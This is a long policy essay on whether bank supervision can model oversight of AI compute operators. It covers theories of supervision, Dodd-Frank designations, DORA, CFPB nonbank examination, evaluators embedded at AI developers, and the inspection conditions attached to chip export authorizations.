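
Both firms are still bank holding companies, but this is weak evidence that they still like the terms. The government invested $10 billion in each in October 2008. Under a 2010 law, a large bank holding company that took such an investment stays under Federal Reserve supervision even if it gives up its banks, unless it wins an exemption.

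Other firms got help without accepting bank supervision. Days before the two conversions, the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the Treasury then guaranteed money market funds. In return, the government took nearly 80 percent of AIG but charged the funds only modest fees. Congress soon barred the Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds in this way again, but lifted the ban temporarily in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve also set up a program to support them. Later that year, the Federal Reserve bought the bonds of ordinary companies.

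Emergency help is worth less than a bank's standing privileges because no firm can count on it. Lehman, for example, did not get any. But the mere chance of a rescue weakens the bargain, because a government can trade a benefit for supervision only if it is willing to refuse that benefit to firms that decline supervision, even when refusing would cause harm.

### Three theories of bank supervision

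These events help to choose between rival explanations of why bank supervision exists. Corrigan described an exchange in which banks take on special duties in return for the safety net. The legal scholar Mehrsa Baradaran developed a broader version in *Banking and the Social Contract* (2014). Baradaran argues that banks could not operate as they do without state support, so they owe the public careful management, fair treatment of customers, and service to people they might otherwise turn away as unprofitable.

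The withdrawals of the 1970s and the conversions of 2008 fit the idea of an exchange, because firms responded to changes in what each side offered. The laws of 1865 and 1980 fit it badly, because Congress no longer waited for banks to agree. Baradaran's social contract can accommodate these laws, because in political theory the benefits of living under a state can give people duties under a social contract they never signed. But this makes it a theory of what banks owe, which is little help in predicting whether a particular firm will accept examiners.

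In Meyer's explanation, supervisors watch banks because the government may bear part of their losses. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) describes supervision as the management of residual risk, the risk that remains after bankers have done their own part. Bankers make the everyday decisions, and officials take an interest because the government has in effect guaranteed the system as a whole. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs review of a book by the same two scholars, explains why rules alone are not enough on this view. Banks can profit by obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, so someone needs the discretion to respond.

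This explanation doesn't depend on whether banks consent, and it has some early support. When New York set up an insurance fund for bank debts in 1829, the state also appointed commissioners to inspect the banks that paid into the fund. The federal record supports the explanation less clearly. From the 1860s, the Treasury guaranteed the notes of failed national banks, but it held the banks' bonds as security, so the public stood to lose fairly little. Deposit insurance came seventy years after the first federal examiners. Conti-Brown and Vanatta accept this and say the public commitment became definite only in the New Deal. They think supervisors in the decades before had tried and failed to manage risks that should have belonged to private banks.

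The rescues of money market funds also fit poorly with this explanation. The government took on the funds' risk in 2008 and again in 2020, but never sent bank-style examiners into them. Public risk may be a good reason to supervise a firm, but it does not always lead to supervision.

Menand regards creating money as a public function. When a bank lends someone $100,000, it usually credits the borrower's account, and the borrower can spend the new deposit like any other money, although nobody had to save it first. In his account, Congress handed this function to specially chartered private banks so that the supply of money could expand and contract. He therefore sees supervisors as "outsourcers" who watch over bank managers much as a client watches a contractor. He contrasts this with what he calls the licensing model, which covers the more familiar ideas that supervisors enforce rules, fill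 gaps in them, or protect the insurance fund.

The outsourcing theory explains the 1860s well. National banks were already issuing money, so they had examiners long before they had a safety net, and the 1865 tax shut down issuers that the federal government had not authorized. The theory also explains why examiners have such wide discretion, because a client can complain about a contractor's bad work even if the work is legal.

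Money market funds are also a problem for Menand's theory, because people use their shares much like bank deposits. He answers that the government made a mistake. Beginning in the 1950s, it let nonbanks expand the money supply, which made a bank charter less valuable. It then let banks into unrelated businesses, which weakened the reason for supervising them so closely. He may be right, but because he counts the main exceptions to his theory as mistakes, it is more convincing as advice to Congress than as an account of what Congress has done.

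Conti-Brown and Vanatta doubt that supervision has any single purpose, and American Affairs recounts some of the evidence from their book. During the Second World War, bank supervisors helped to identify and confiscate Japanese-owned property, and encouraged banks to buy government bonds. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress gave them new duties to fight discriminatory lending and protect consumers, against the wishes of all three federal agencies. Civil rights and consumer groups had lobbied for these duties because supervisors could influence whom banks lent to. Compute operators should expect something similar, because an agency with access to every large AI data center in the country would be useful for many purposes not mentioned when the operators agreed to supervision.

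The privileges explain which charter and supervisor a bank chose much better than they explain why banks have supervisors at all. This matters for compute operators because most of them would be deciding whether to have a supervisor, not which one to have. The government could justify examination without offering privileges, either by citing public risks such as the theft of model weights or by arguing that an operator who checks customers on the government's behalf is doing public work. Neither argument would make operators more willing to be supervised.

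### Supervision shrank while the privileges stayed

A bargain can bring firms under supervision without keeping the supervision strong. Since October 2025, American agencies have cut back bank examination in several ways. None of these measures took away banks' deposit insurance or their access to the discount window and the payment system.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a 30 percent cut in the staff of its supervision division. Banking Dive reported that the stated aim was a flatter organization. Under new principles the Federal Reserve issued in November 2025, examiners should put material financial risks ahead of procedural and documentation shortcomings and should not assume that existing practices still apply, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025). Bowman insisted in the announcement that the agency was sharpening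 its focus, not narrowing it (Federal Reserve 2025). Industry groups praised the principles, while Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, criticized them (Sweet 2025).

The OCC and FDIC then wrote their own version into a regulation that took effect in November 2026. For decades, some courts had used a standard that John Horne, who led the agency that oversaw savings and loans, gave Congress in 1966. He said a practice was unsafe or unsound if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule, possible harm to the bank is no longer enough to make a practice unsafe or unsound.

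The rule is a little broader than that suggests, because officials can also act if a practice is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. That could cover some harms that will probably never happen. Officials must also adjust the standard to each bank, and according to the OCC's summary, a smaller harm counts as material when the bank is riskier.

The agencies argue that examiners have limited time and should spend it on problems that could make a bank fail. In the Federal Register, they cite the failures of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks lost deposits quickly because of underlying financial weaknesses. They also want to leave bank boards more room for business judgment. Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports their case. The Federal Reserve's review counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, so a long list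 of criticisms doesn't make a bank safe. But the same review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems, which doesn't support making it harder for them to escalate.

Democratic senators have objected at most stages. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in February, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and four colleagues asked the OCC and FDIC to withdraw the proposed rule. According to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*, they argued that the rule would make examiners ignore unlikely catastrophes and wait until harm was evident, when it might be too late.

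Senators also wrote to Bowman after the Wall Street Journal reported in January that the Federal Reserve had sidelined examiners following complaints from bank executives. If the report is true, this would damage supervision more than any change in the rules, because other examiners would learn that they could lose their posts over tough findings. The senators acknowledged that their criticism depended on whether the report was accurate.

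The agencies have also proposed revising the CAMELS examination ratings. In a July letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked them to amend the proposal so that supervisors would still deal with risks before they became serious problems. In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganize supervision into five regions. It also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

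Warren returned to the subject that same month, calling on the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticisms. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled threats. Her warning seems to be one of the stronger objections to a standard based on likely financial harm. A weakness in a bank's computer security may cause no losses for years and then a large one overnight, and if AI makes attacks cheaper, past losses become a poor guide to how likely a large loss is.

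Banks have good reason to welcome most of these changes. In the previous section's example, a bank paid $13 million a year for compliance and examinations and came out $15 million ahead of its best alternative. If that cost fell to $9 million, the bank would be $19 million ahead, and its deposits would still be insured on the same terms. The government would get less supervision in exchange for the same privileges.

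Very little in the bargain prevents this. Congress sets the deposit insurance limit by statute, and millions of voters would notice if it fell. But officials control the intensity of supervision through staffing, manuals and private conversations, and hardly anyone outside the industry can see when it changes. Insured depositors have no particular reason to complain. Even the insurance premium is an unreliable check, because the FDIC uses examiners' ratings to set it, so a more lenient examiner can lower a bank's premium as well as its compliance costs.

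The agencies could be right, and the public may lose little from the change if examiners really were spending their time on paperwork. But the privileges do not determine how much supervision banks get, which has risen and fallen while banks kept their safety net throughout. Menand describes an earlier retreat in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the agencies relied more on fixed rules about shareholders' equity and expected shareholders to control risk. After the 2008 crisis, the agencies revived close supervision and added stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. By 2020 they were cutting back again.

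American Affairs suggested in late 2025 that the retreat would have limits, because supervision is too useful for any administration to give up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Treasury would drive financial regulatory policy. A White House order had also called for a strategy to stop banks from unfairly refusing customers, which supervisors with wide discretion would be well placed to carry out. The cuts since then make the forecast look somewhat optimistic. But the agencies keep their statutory right to enter banks and question staff, and banks still need their charters, so a later administration could rebuild supervision without having to persuade banks to come back.

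Congress could tie compute operators' benefits more closely to supervision. For example, it could make a benefit lapse unless the agency had fully examined the operator within the past year. Operators would then have a reason to want the agency properly staffed. Banks have no such reason, because their deposits stay insured even when examiners are late.

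## What happened to supervision that came without privileges?

American banks have had both privileges and examiners since the 1860s, so their history can't show how long supervision would last without privileges. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, comes closer to a test. Title I let a council of regulators place large financial firms that were not banks under Federal Reserve supervision, without giving them a bank's access to Federal Reserve loans. Title VIII let the same council choose important payment and clearing systems for closer supervision, and allowed them Federal Reserve accounts and emergency loans. No firms remain designated under Title I, but all eight systems the council chose under Title VIII do.

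### Four firms under Title I

The voting members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of the federal financial regulators, and an insurance expert whom the President appoints. Two-thirds of them, including the Treasury Secretary, have to agree before the council can designate a firm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). A designated firm has to meet Federal Reserve standards for capital, ready cash and risk management, and plan for its own orderly failure.

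In the inequality, B was close to zero. Designation did not let a firm borrow at the discount window or offer insured deposits. Some critics thought it would still lower a firm's borrowing costs, because lenders might expect the government to rescue any firm it had officially called important. None of the four firms fought to keep this benefit, if it existed.

| Firm | Business | Designated | Released | How it ended |
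|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, 6 to 3 |
| GE Capital | Lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | Unanimous council vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of Title I. Before it was released from designation, it sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent. In a U.S. Treasury statement, then-Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process," meaning that a firm could get out by becoming safer. On this view, supervision without privileges can work because firms will shrink to escape it. But General Electric also wanted to return to manufacturing, so designation probably explains only part of GE Capital's shrinkage.

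AIG changed less while it was under supervision. Gelzinis (2017), writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objected to its release because it still had $500 billion of assets, compared with $549 billion when the council designated it. However, size is a crude measure of risk, and the vote did not follow party lines exactly. According to *And Then There Was One* (2017), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, the heads of the FDIC, the consumer bureau and the housing finance agency voted against release, but the chair of the Federal Reserve voted for it. President Obama had appointed the chair, Janet Yellen.

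Prudential had grown since its designation. National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* reported that Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, cited a detailed analysis showing no significant risk that the company could threaten financial stability. The Congressional Research Service doubted this because much of the council's published evidence either suggested the opposite or was redacted.

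The insurers left supervision before it took full effect. The Congressional Research Service states that the Federal Reserve never finished the special standards for designated firms, so they never applied to any of the four. But the Federal Reserve issued an order for GE Capital in July 2015, and American Banker's *GE Capital No Longer a Systemic Threat* reported that the company faced higher capital and liquidity requirements, so the agency's statement seems to be right only about the insurers. MetLife and Prudential were mostly resisting future costs, which they could not measure because nobody had written the rules. Compute operators would be in the same position if Congress created a supervisor first and left the standards for later.

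### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife learned in July 2013 that the Financial Stability Oversight Council was considering it for designation. Over the next 14 months, it met with council staff 12 times and handed over more than 21,000 pages. The council designated it anyway, by 9 votes to 1, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer canceled the designation because the council had departed from its own guidance on two points without admitting it, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

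The guidance used a company's size, its interconnectedness and how easily other firms could replace it to estimate how much damage its troubles could do, and used its debts, its need for short-term funding and the regulation it already faced to judge how likely it was to get into trouble. For MetLife, the council used all six factors only to estimate the damage and made no finding about how likely trouble was. An agency can change its position if it explains why, but the council insisted that this had always been its position and so did not explain the change.

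The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as something severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy". The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife but did not estimate how much they would lose, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, the council noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security and could suffer losses if MetLife got into difficulty. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. A bank that has lent $100 against $90 of good collateral has $100 at stake but should lose only about $10 if the borrower defaults. The council answered that lenders who seized the collateral and sold it would push down prices and hurt other investors. That is a reasonable worry, but the council did not estimate this effect either.

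The council argued that Dodd-Frank did not require a cost-benefit analysis. Judge Collyer held that the council could not count the benefits of designation and leave out the costs. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants. MetLife had claimed that supervision would cost it billions of dollars and might force it to raise prices and leave some markets, but Collyer did not decide whether that was true.

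None of this made it illegal to supervise a firm that gets no privileges. Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business made it ineligible for designation, and the council could have tried again with a better analysis. A privilege would not have fixed the first two faults, but it might have made the third easier to fix, since the council could have weighed the privilege's value against the cost of supervision.

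The Obama administration appealed, but Donald Trump took office before the appeals court ruled. Schroeder, in *U.S. Regulator Pulls Back from MetLife’s ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Designation*, reported in January 2018 that the government and MetLife had jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal. MetLife had won on administrative law grounds, and the change of president made that victory permanent.

An agency that chose individual compute operators for supervision would be open to similar lawsuits. It would have to follow its own published criteria, estimate the harm it feared and probably consider the costs. Estimating harm would be difficult, because there is much less history of stolen model weights than of failed financial firms. Congress could reduce the problem by writing a threshold into the law, such as a quantity of computing power, and requiring supervision of every operator above it.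 It already does something like this for bank holding companies, which automatically face tougher standards once they reach a certain size.

### A power that nobody uses

No public record shows the council starting to designate another firm since 2014. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a committee of inspectors general, examined this. The charter of the council's designation committee calls for a meeting every quarter, but the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because the council had not picked any company for it to discuss. The inspectors did not think this had stopped the council from doing its job, since other committees watch for risks. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

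Each change of administration has also changed the guidance. In 2019 the council made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis. In 2023 it dropped both requirements, and in March 2026 it proposed restoring them (Federal Register, 2026). Under the proposal, the council would first try to address a risky activity across the whole financial system. It would designate a single firm only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs, taking into account how likely the firm was to get into trouble. It would also tell the firm what it could do to avoid designation.

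These changes would write much of MetLife's case into policy. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups object that the changes would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the financial system. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting says the council was still working toward a final version. In September the council voted on its budget and minutes, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance.

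The Congressional Research Service offers three possible reasons why Title I faded: no dangerous firms remain, council members don't believe designation helps, or the power was politically untenable. It finds several signs that the power was untenable. The council designated only four firms, so they could complain that the government had singled them out. Three were insurers, which states have traditionally regulated, so the industry could describe designation as a backdoor federal takeover. The process was slow and secretive, and the Federal Reserve never managed to explain how bank-style rules would make an insurer safer.

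The lack of privileges is not on that list. It may still have mattered, because a firm that gains nothing from supervision has good reason to press the other complaints. But a government that added a privilege and repeated the other mistakes might well get the same result.

### The eight utilities under Title VIII

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. If one bank goes bankrupt owing another money on a contract, the clearing house pays the bank that is owed, so many firms depend on the clearing house surviving. In July 2012 the council voted unanimously to designate eight "financial market utilities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supervision of U.S. Payment, Clearing, and Settlement Systems*. The term covers clearing houses and systems that make payments or complete securities trades. The eight include the Options Clearing Corporation, the Chicago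 Mercantile Exchange's clearing business and CHIPS, a network for large payments between banks.

The supervision is demanding. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, officials must examine each utility at least once a year. A utility must give 60 days' notice of any change to its rules or operations that could materially affect risk, and cannot go ahead if its supervisor objects. It can make an emergency change immediately but must report it within 24 hours, and the supervisor may tell it to reverse the change. Supervisors can use most of the enforcement powers they have over insured banks.

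In return, the Federal Reserve may give a utility an account that is useful every day, along with payment services and interest on its balance. A utility may never need a loan, and its access to loans is much narrower than a bank's. The Federal Reserve can lend to it only in "unusual or exigent circumstances", after a majority of the Federal Reserve's board agrees and consults the Treasury Secretary, and only if the utility shows that it can't get enough credit from banks.

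The council has not added or removed a utility since 2012. In May 2026 it heard a report on its periodic review of the eight utilities, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

Opponents have tried several times to remove Title VIII. The House cut it from its version of the bill in 2009, but the Senate restored it. A Senate bill proposed repeal in 2012, and in November 2017 the House Financial Services Committee voted 33 to 25 for another repeal bill. The majority gave its reasons in the committee's *Restoring Financial Market Freedom Act of 2017* (2019).

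The main objection was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. Sheila Bair, a former chairman of the FDIC, had told the committee that access to the discount window "opens up taxpayers to potential losses" and gives designated utilities an advantage over their competitors. The majority added that officially designating a firm as important encourages everyone to expect a rescue. Its report describes access to loans as immediate, which overstates the privilege because the statute sets conditions. But those conditions do not fully answer Bair's objection, because the Federal Reserve could probably find that all of them had been met if a clearing house were about to fail in a panic, and the clearing house's managers know this in advance.

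Defenders of Title VIII can reply that the government would be under pressure to rescue a large clearing house even if no statute mentioned it, so it is better to examine the clearing house beforehand. This seems to me a good argument for supervision, but it doesn't show that the loans are necessary.

The objection would matter for compute operators mainly if the government protected them from losses, which a faster permit, for example, would not do.

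The same committee report states the charter bargain plainly. The majority argued that firms without a federal safety net should not be regulated as intrusively as insured banks, because taxpayers do not stand behind those firms. It therefore wanted to remove both the loans and the added supervision. A compute operator could use this argument against examiners, but it assumes that only risks to public money are worth supervising.

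### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Title VIII and Title I differed in many ways besides privileges, so this comparison alone can't show that privileges explain why Title VIII lasted and Title I, which offered none, failed.

| | Title I firms | Title VIII utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve account and emergency loans | Not included | Allowed |
| Main supervisor | New: the Federal Reserve | Same agency as before |
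| Review of the designation | At least once a year | No fixed schedule in the statute |
| Challenge in court after a failed appeal to the council | Yes | No |
| Designated at the peak | 4 | 8 |
| Designated now | 0 | 8 |

The legal differences alone could explain much of the result. MetLife could go to court, while a utility that loses its appeal to the council cannot. The council had to reconsider AIG and Prudential every year, which gave a new administration a regular chance to release them. To release a utility, the administration would have to raise the question on its own initiative.

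The utilities also had less to object to. They kept their existing regulators, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the lack of controversy to this and to the program's focus on risk management. It says access to the Federal Reserve balances the costs of designation, but does not say this access is why the program survived.

Clearing houses had another reason to be content with Dodd-Frank. Title VII of the Act brought them new business by requiring traders to send many of their private derivatives contracts through clearing houses. For some, this may have been worth more than an account at the Federal Reserve. The benefit is easy to overlook because the government gave them customers instead of money.

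Of the four Title I firms, AIG and GE Capital had taken federal help during the crisis and MetLife and Prudential had not, according to American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*. AIG did not contest its designation, but Prudential appealed to the council and MetLife went to court. Perhaps firms that have already received public help find it harder to refuse supervision, though four firms are too few to do more than suggest this.

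The comparison suggests that supervision is easier to sustain when firms have no strong reason to fight it. Ways to achieve this include granting firms a privilege, keeping a familiar regulator, and giving firms fewer chances to escape supervision.

### Cloud companies that already have examiners

Some of the largest compute operators are already subject to oversight because they supply banks. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine banks' contractors. Title VIII has a similar rule for contractors that perform a service integral to a designated utility. That rule could apply to Google, which agreed in 2021 to move the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems to its cloud.

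The European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws that apply directly to important suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and it has the EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which technology suppliers are critical to the financial system. In November 2025 they published a list of 19, including the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then oversee.

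| Law | Who is covered | What officials may do | What happens if the supplier resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | Contractors that perform certain services for banks | Examine that work | Mainly pressure through the banks that use it |
| EU DORA | Suppliers on the critical list | Demand information, investigate, inspect premises, recommend changes | Daily penalties for blocking an investigation; as a last resort, banks may have to stop using the supplier |
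| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Demand information, order expert reviews, investigate, give directions | Public censure, or limits on supplying financial firms |

DORA's penalties can reach 1 percent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. A supplier with €100 billion in annual turnover could owe about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. But officials can use these penalties only to get information, not to force a supplier to make the changes they recommend. A supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation, and may explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, officials can make the refusal public, and national regulators can eventually tell banks to suspend their use of the service.

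None of these laws offers suppliers anything like a master account, and EU suppliers even pay for their own oversight. In return, they keep their access to customers in the financial industry. Suppose a cloud company makes €500 million a year from European banks, and oversight costs it €20 million. It will accept the oversight without any public benefit, because it could lose the banks' business if it refused. The government has this leverage over the supplier because it already supervises the banks.

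This may be the most useful precedent for compute operators. If Congress supervised AI developers, as Wills proposes, it could let them train their largest models only in data centers that accepted examiners. Operators would then want to be examined to keep those customers. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centers, although Congress could directly require that developer to accept examiners. The examinations would also need a new purpose, since officials now look only at the services that banks rely on.

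In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. When they asked for more information, Amazon was wary and wanted to know how the Federal Reserve would store and use it. Also in August 2019, after a hacker had stolen data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud, Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked the council to consider designating the leading cloud companies under Title VIII. The council has never designated them.

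While the EU was drafting DORA, technology trade groups objected to rules for suppliers based outside Europe. The final law requires a critical supplier from elsewhere to set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation if it wants to keep serving financial firms. DORA also lets a supplier that has not been designated as critical ask to be. Lawmakers evidently thought some suppliers might want the status, perhaps to reassure customers. British regulators, by contrast, prohibited designated suppliers from suggesting that oversight amounts to official approval. This protects customers from misleading advertising, but it also removes one of the few benefits a supplier could gain from designation.

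The British law also shows that a government can easily leave such a power unused. Its detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone, even though an Amazon outage had disrupted British banks in October 2025.

### Lenders under the consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank also created, has run a much larger program of supervision without privileges. It can examine nonbank mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. It can also examine the larger firms in other markets it selects by rule, such as debt collection. Outside those groups, it can examine individual firms that it has reason to think pose a risk to consumers. None of these firms get deposit insurance or Federal Reserve loans in return.

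The program began in 2012, and the bureau has survived two major challenges in the Supreme Court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that the President must be able to dismiss the bureau's director at will, but let the bureau continue. In 2024 it rejected a payday lending group's claim that it was unconstitutional to fund the bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. Both cases were about how Congress had set up the bureau, so neither decided whether a government owes a firm anything in return for examining it.

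The bureau has done much worse in politics. In April 2025 its leaders told staff to halve the number of examinations and shift their attention back to banks. Nonbank firms accounted for more than 60 percent of the bureau's supervision by then, and the leaders wanted to return to the 2012 share of about 30 percent. If the bureau carried out both instructions, nonbanks would get roughly a quarter as much supervision as before, while banks would lose much less.

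In May 2025 Congress overturned a rule that would have let the bureau examine the largest payment apps. That same month, the bureau withdrew an order that Google had challenged in court, which placed Google's payments subsidiary under supervision. In July Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve. The bureau still exists, and Russell Vought, who oversaw most of these changes as acting director, attended the council's July 2026 meeting in that role, according to the U.S. Treasury.

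The shift toward banks is some evidence that firms without privileges escape first when supervision shrinks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Republicans had opposed the bureau since its creation, and the bureau's leaders also wanted to leave more of the work to the states. Bank supervision has also shrunk in the same period, despite the banks' privileges. But the program operated for about thirteen years before the cuts, far longer than Title I, so a government can examine firms for a long time without giving them privileges. The program covered whole markets, which made it harder for any one lender to argue that officials had singled it out.

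### Evaluators whom AI developers invited in

Two AI developers have accepted something like resident examiners without any law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

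Anthropic and OpenAI both let the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. An evaluator can embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release or order a change. By contrast, bank examiners' findings are rarely public, but the examiners can require a bank to act on them.

METR's early work at Anthropic shows the value and the limits of its access. In November, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish that finding. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even if that concern is genuine, outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion.

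The developers presumably gain credibility with customers, officials and their own staff. These agreements are therefore the clearest case of firms accepting outside scrutiny without a public privilege, though the firms chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. Developers that expect to look bad have less reason to volunteer. No statute requires either company to keep its evaluators, so each could presumably end or not renew its agreement, if its contracts allow. A company that left might damage its reputation, but it would not lose a license or any other state benefit.

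## Could chip export authorizations pay for supervision?

Permission to receive American AI chips abroad is the closest thing compute operators have to a bank charter. The US government restricts where the most advanced chips can go, so in some countries an operator can't build a large data center without US approval. In 2024 the government offered these operators a standing approval if they accepted inspections and met other conditions.

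The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In October 2022 it began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China, because it feared China would use them for weapons and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), partly because chips could reach China through those countries. The controls also cover chips from foreign factories that use certain American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid the controls by shipping directly from Taiwan.

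An ordinary license covers a limited quantity of goods for a named buyer. An operator that keeps expanding may have to wait for one license after another, without knowing how long each will take.

### The terms of Data Center VEU

Data Center Validated End User (VEU) status lets an approved data center receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. BIS already had a similar "General VEU" status for certain companies in China and India. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) promises operators easier access to chips through the new status "in return for their commitment to fulfill U.S. national security requirements".

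The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires an operator applying for authorization to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevents it. The operator also has to describe its physical security, computer security, staff access rules, suppliers and any dealings with organizations on US sanctions lists. Its security plan has to explain how much computing power each type of use requires, which could help officials notice a customer doing something much larger than it had declared. The operator's national government has to assure the US government that the site will use the technology safely and securely.

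Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then vote. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, they must be unanimous to approve an operator, but a majority can remove one. An approved operator gets a letter listing what it may receive and on what conditions. For example, it may have to keep out anyone who works for a blacklisted organization, limit the computing power it provides to countries of concern, and let US officials inspect the site for compliance.

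BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* requires an approved operator to report every six months on its stock of chips, when they arrived, who received them, how it uses its computing power, and what each customer does with its share. If BIS asks, the operator must open the underlying records to review, including on site. It can use the chips only at its own approved locations and must promptly report any material change. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status, entirely or in part.

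These terms cover much of what an examiner of compute operators would want to know about customers and security. They are narrower than bank examination, because the on-site reviews cover particular records and conditions, while a bank examiner can question any employee and read any document. The regulation also has no equivalent of the "matters requiring attention" that bank examiners issue.

BIS expected only about ten applications. The approval list it printed with the 2024 rule included older General VEUs, such as AMD's and Applied Materials' facilities in China. There seems to be no public record of any operator receiving Data Center VEU status since then. The program therefore shows what terms the government was willing to offer, but not whether operators would have accepted them.

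### A bigger version that never took effect

Operators had little time to try the program, because BIS rewrote it three months later. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a license to export the most advanced chips to any country. It largely exempted 18 close partners, kept a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and gave each remaining country an allowance of chips.

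The allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so a country could import roughly 50,000 of them. A country whose government gave the US government security assurances could get up to twice that allowance.

The rule also split Data Center VEU into two tiers. An operator with national status could build in one country and needed a separate approval for each additional one. Universal status covered sites in many countries with a single approval. BIS would normally decide on a complete application within 30 days, and once approved, the operator only had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new location. In return, the operator had to follow security guidelines and keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power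 in the United States and the close partner countries.

BIS promised that when it granted universal status, it would not add requirements beyond those guidelines. Operators could then have predicted what the bargain would require of them, but BIS would have given up most of the discretion that makes supervision different from an ordinary rule.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that no replacement was coming. BIS formally rescinded the rule that November. The original Data Center VEU came from an earlier rule, so it probably still exists formally.

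Universal status would have been valuable because operators needed a license almost everywhere. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, an operator in Brazil or Malaysia could generally buy the same chips without a license, and so without inspections.

### What Washington asked for in the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to make deals with particular countries. Under a framework agreed in May 2025, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but does not seem to have published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirements include inspections.

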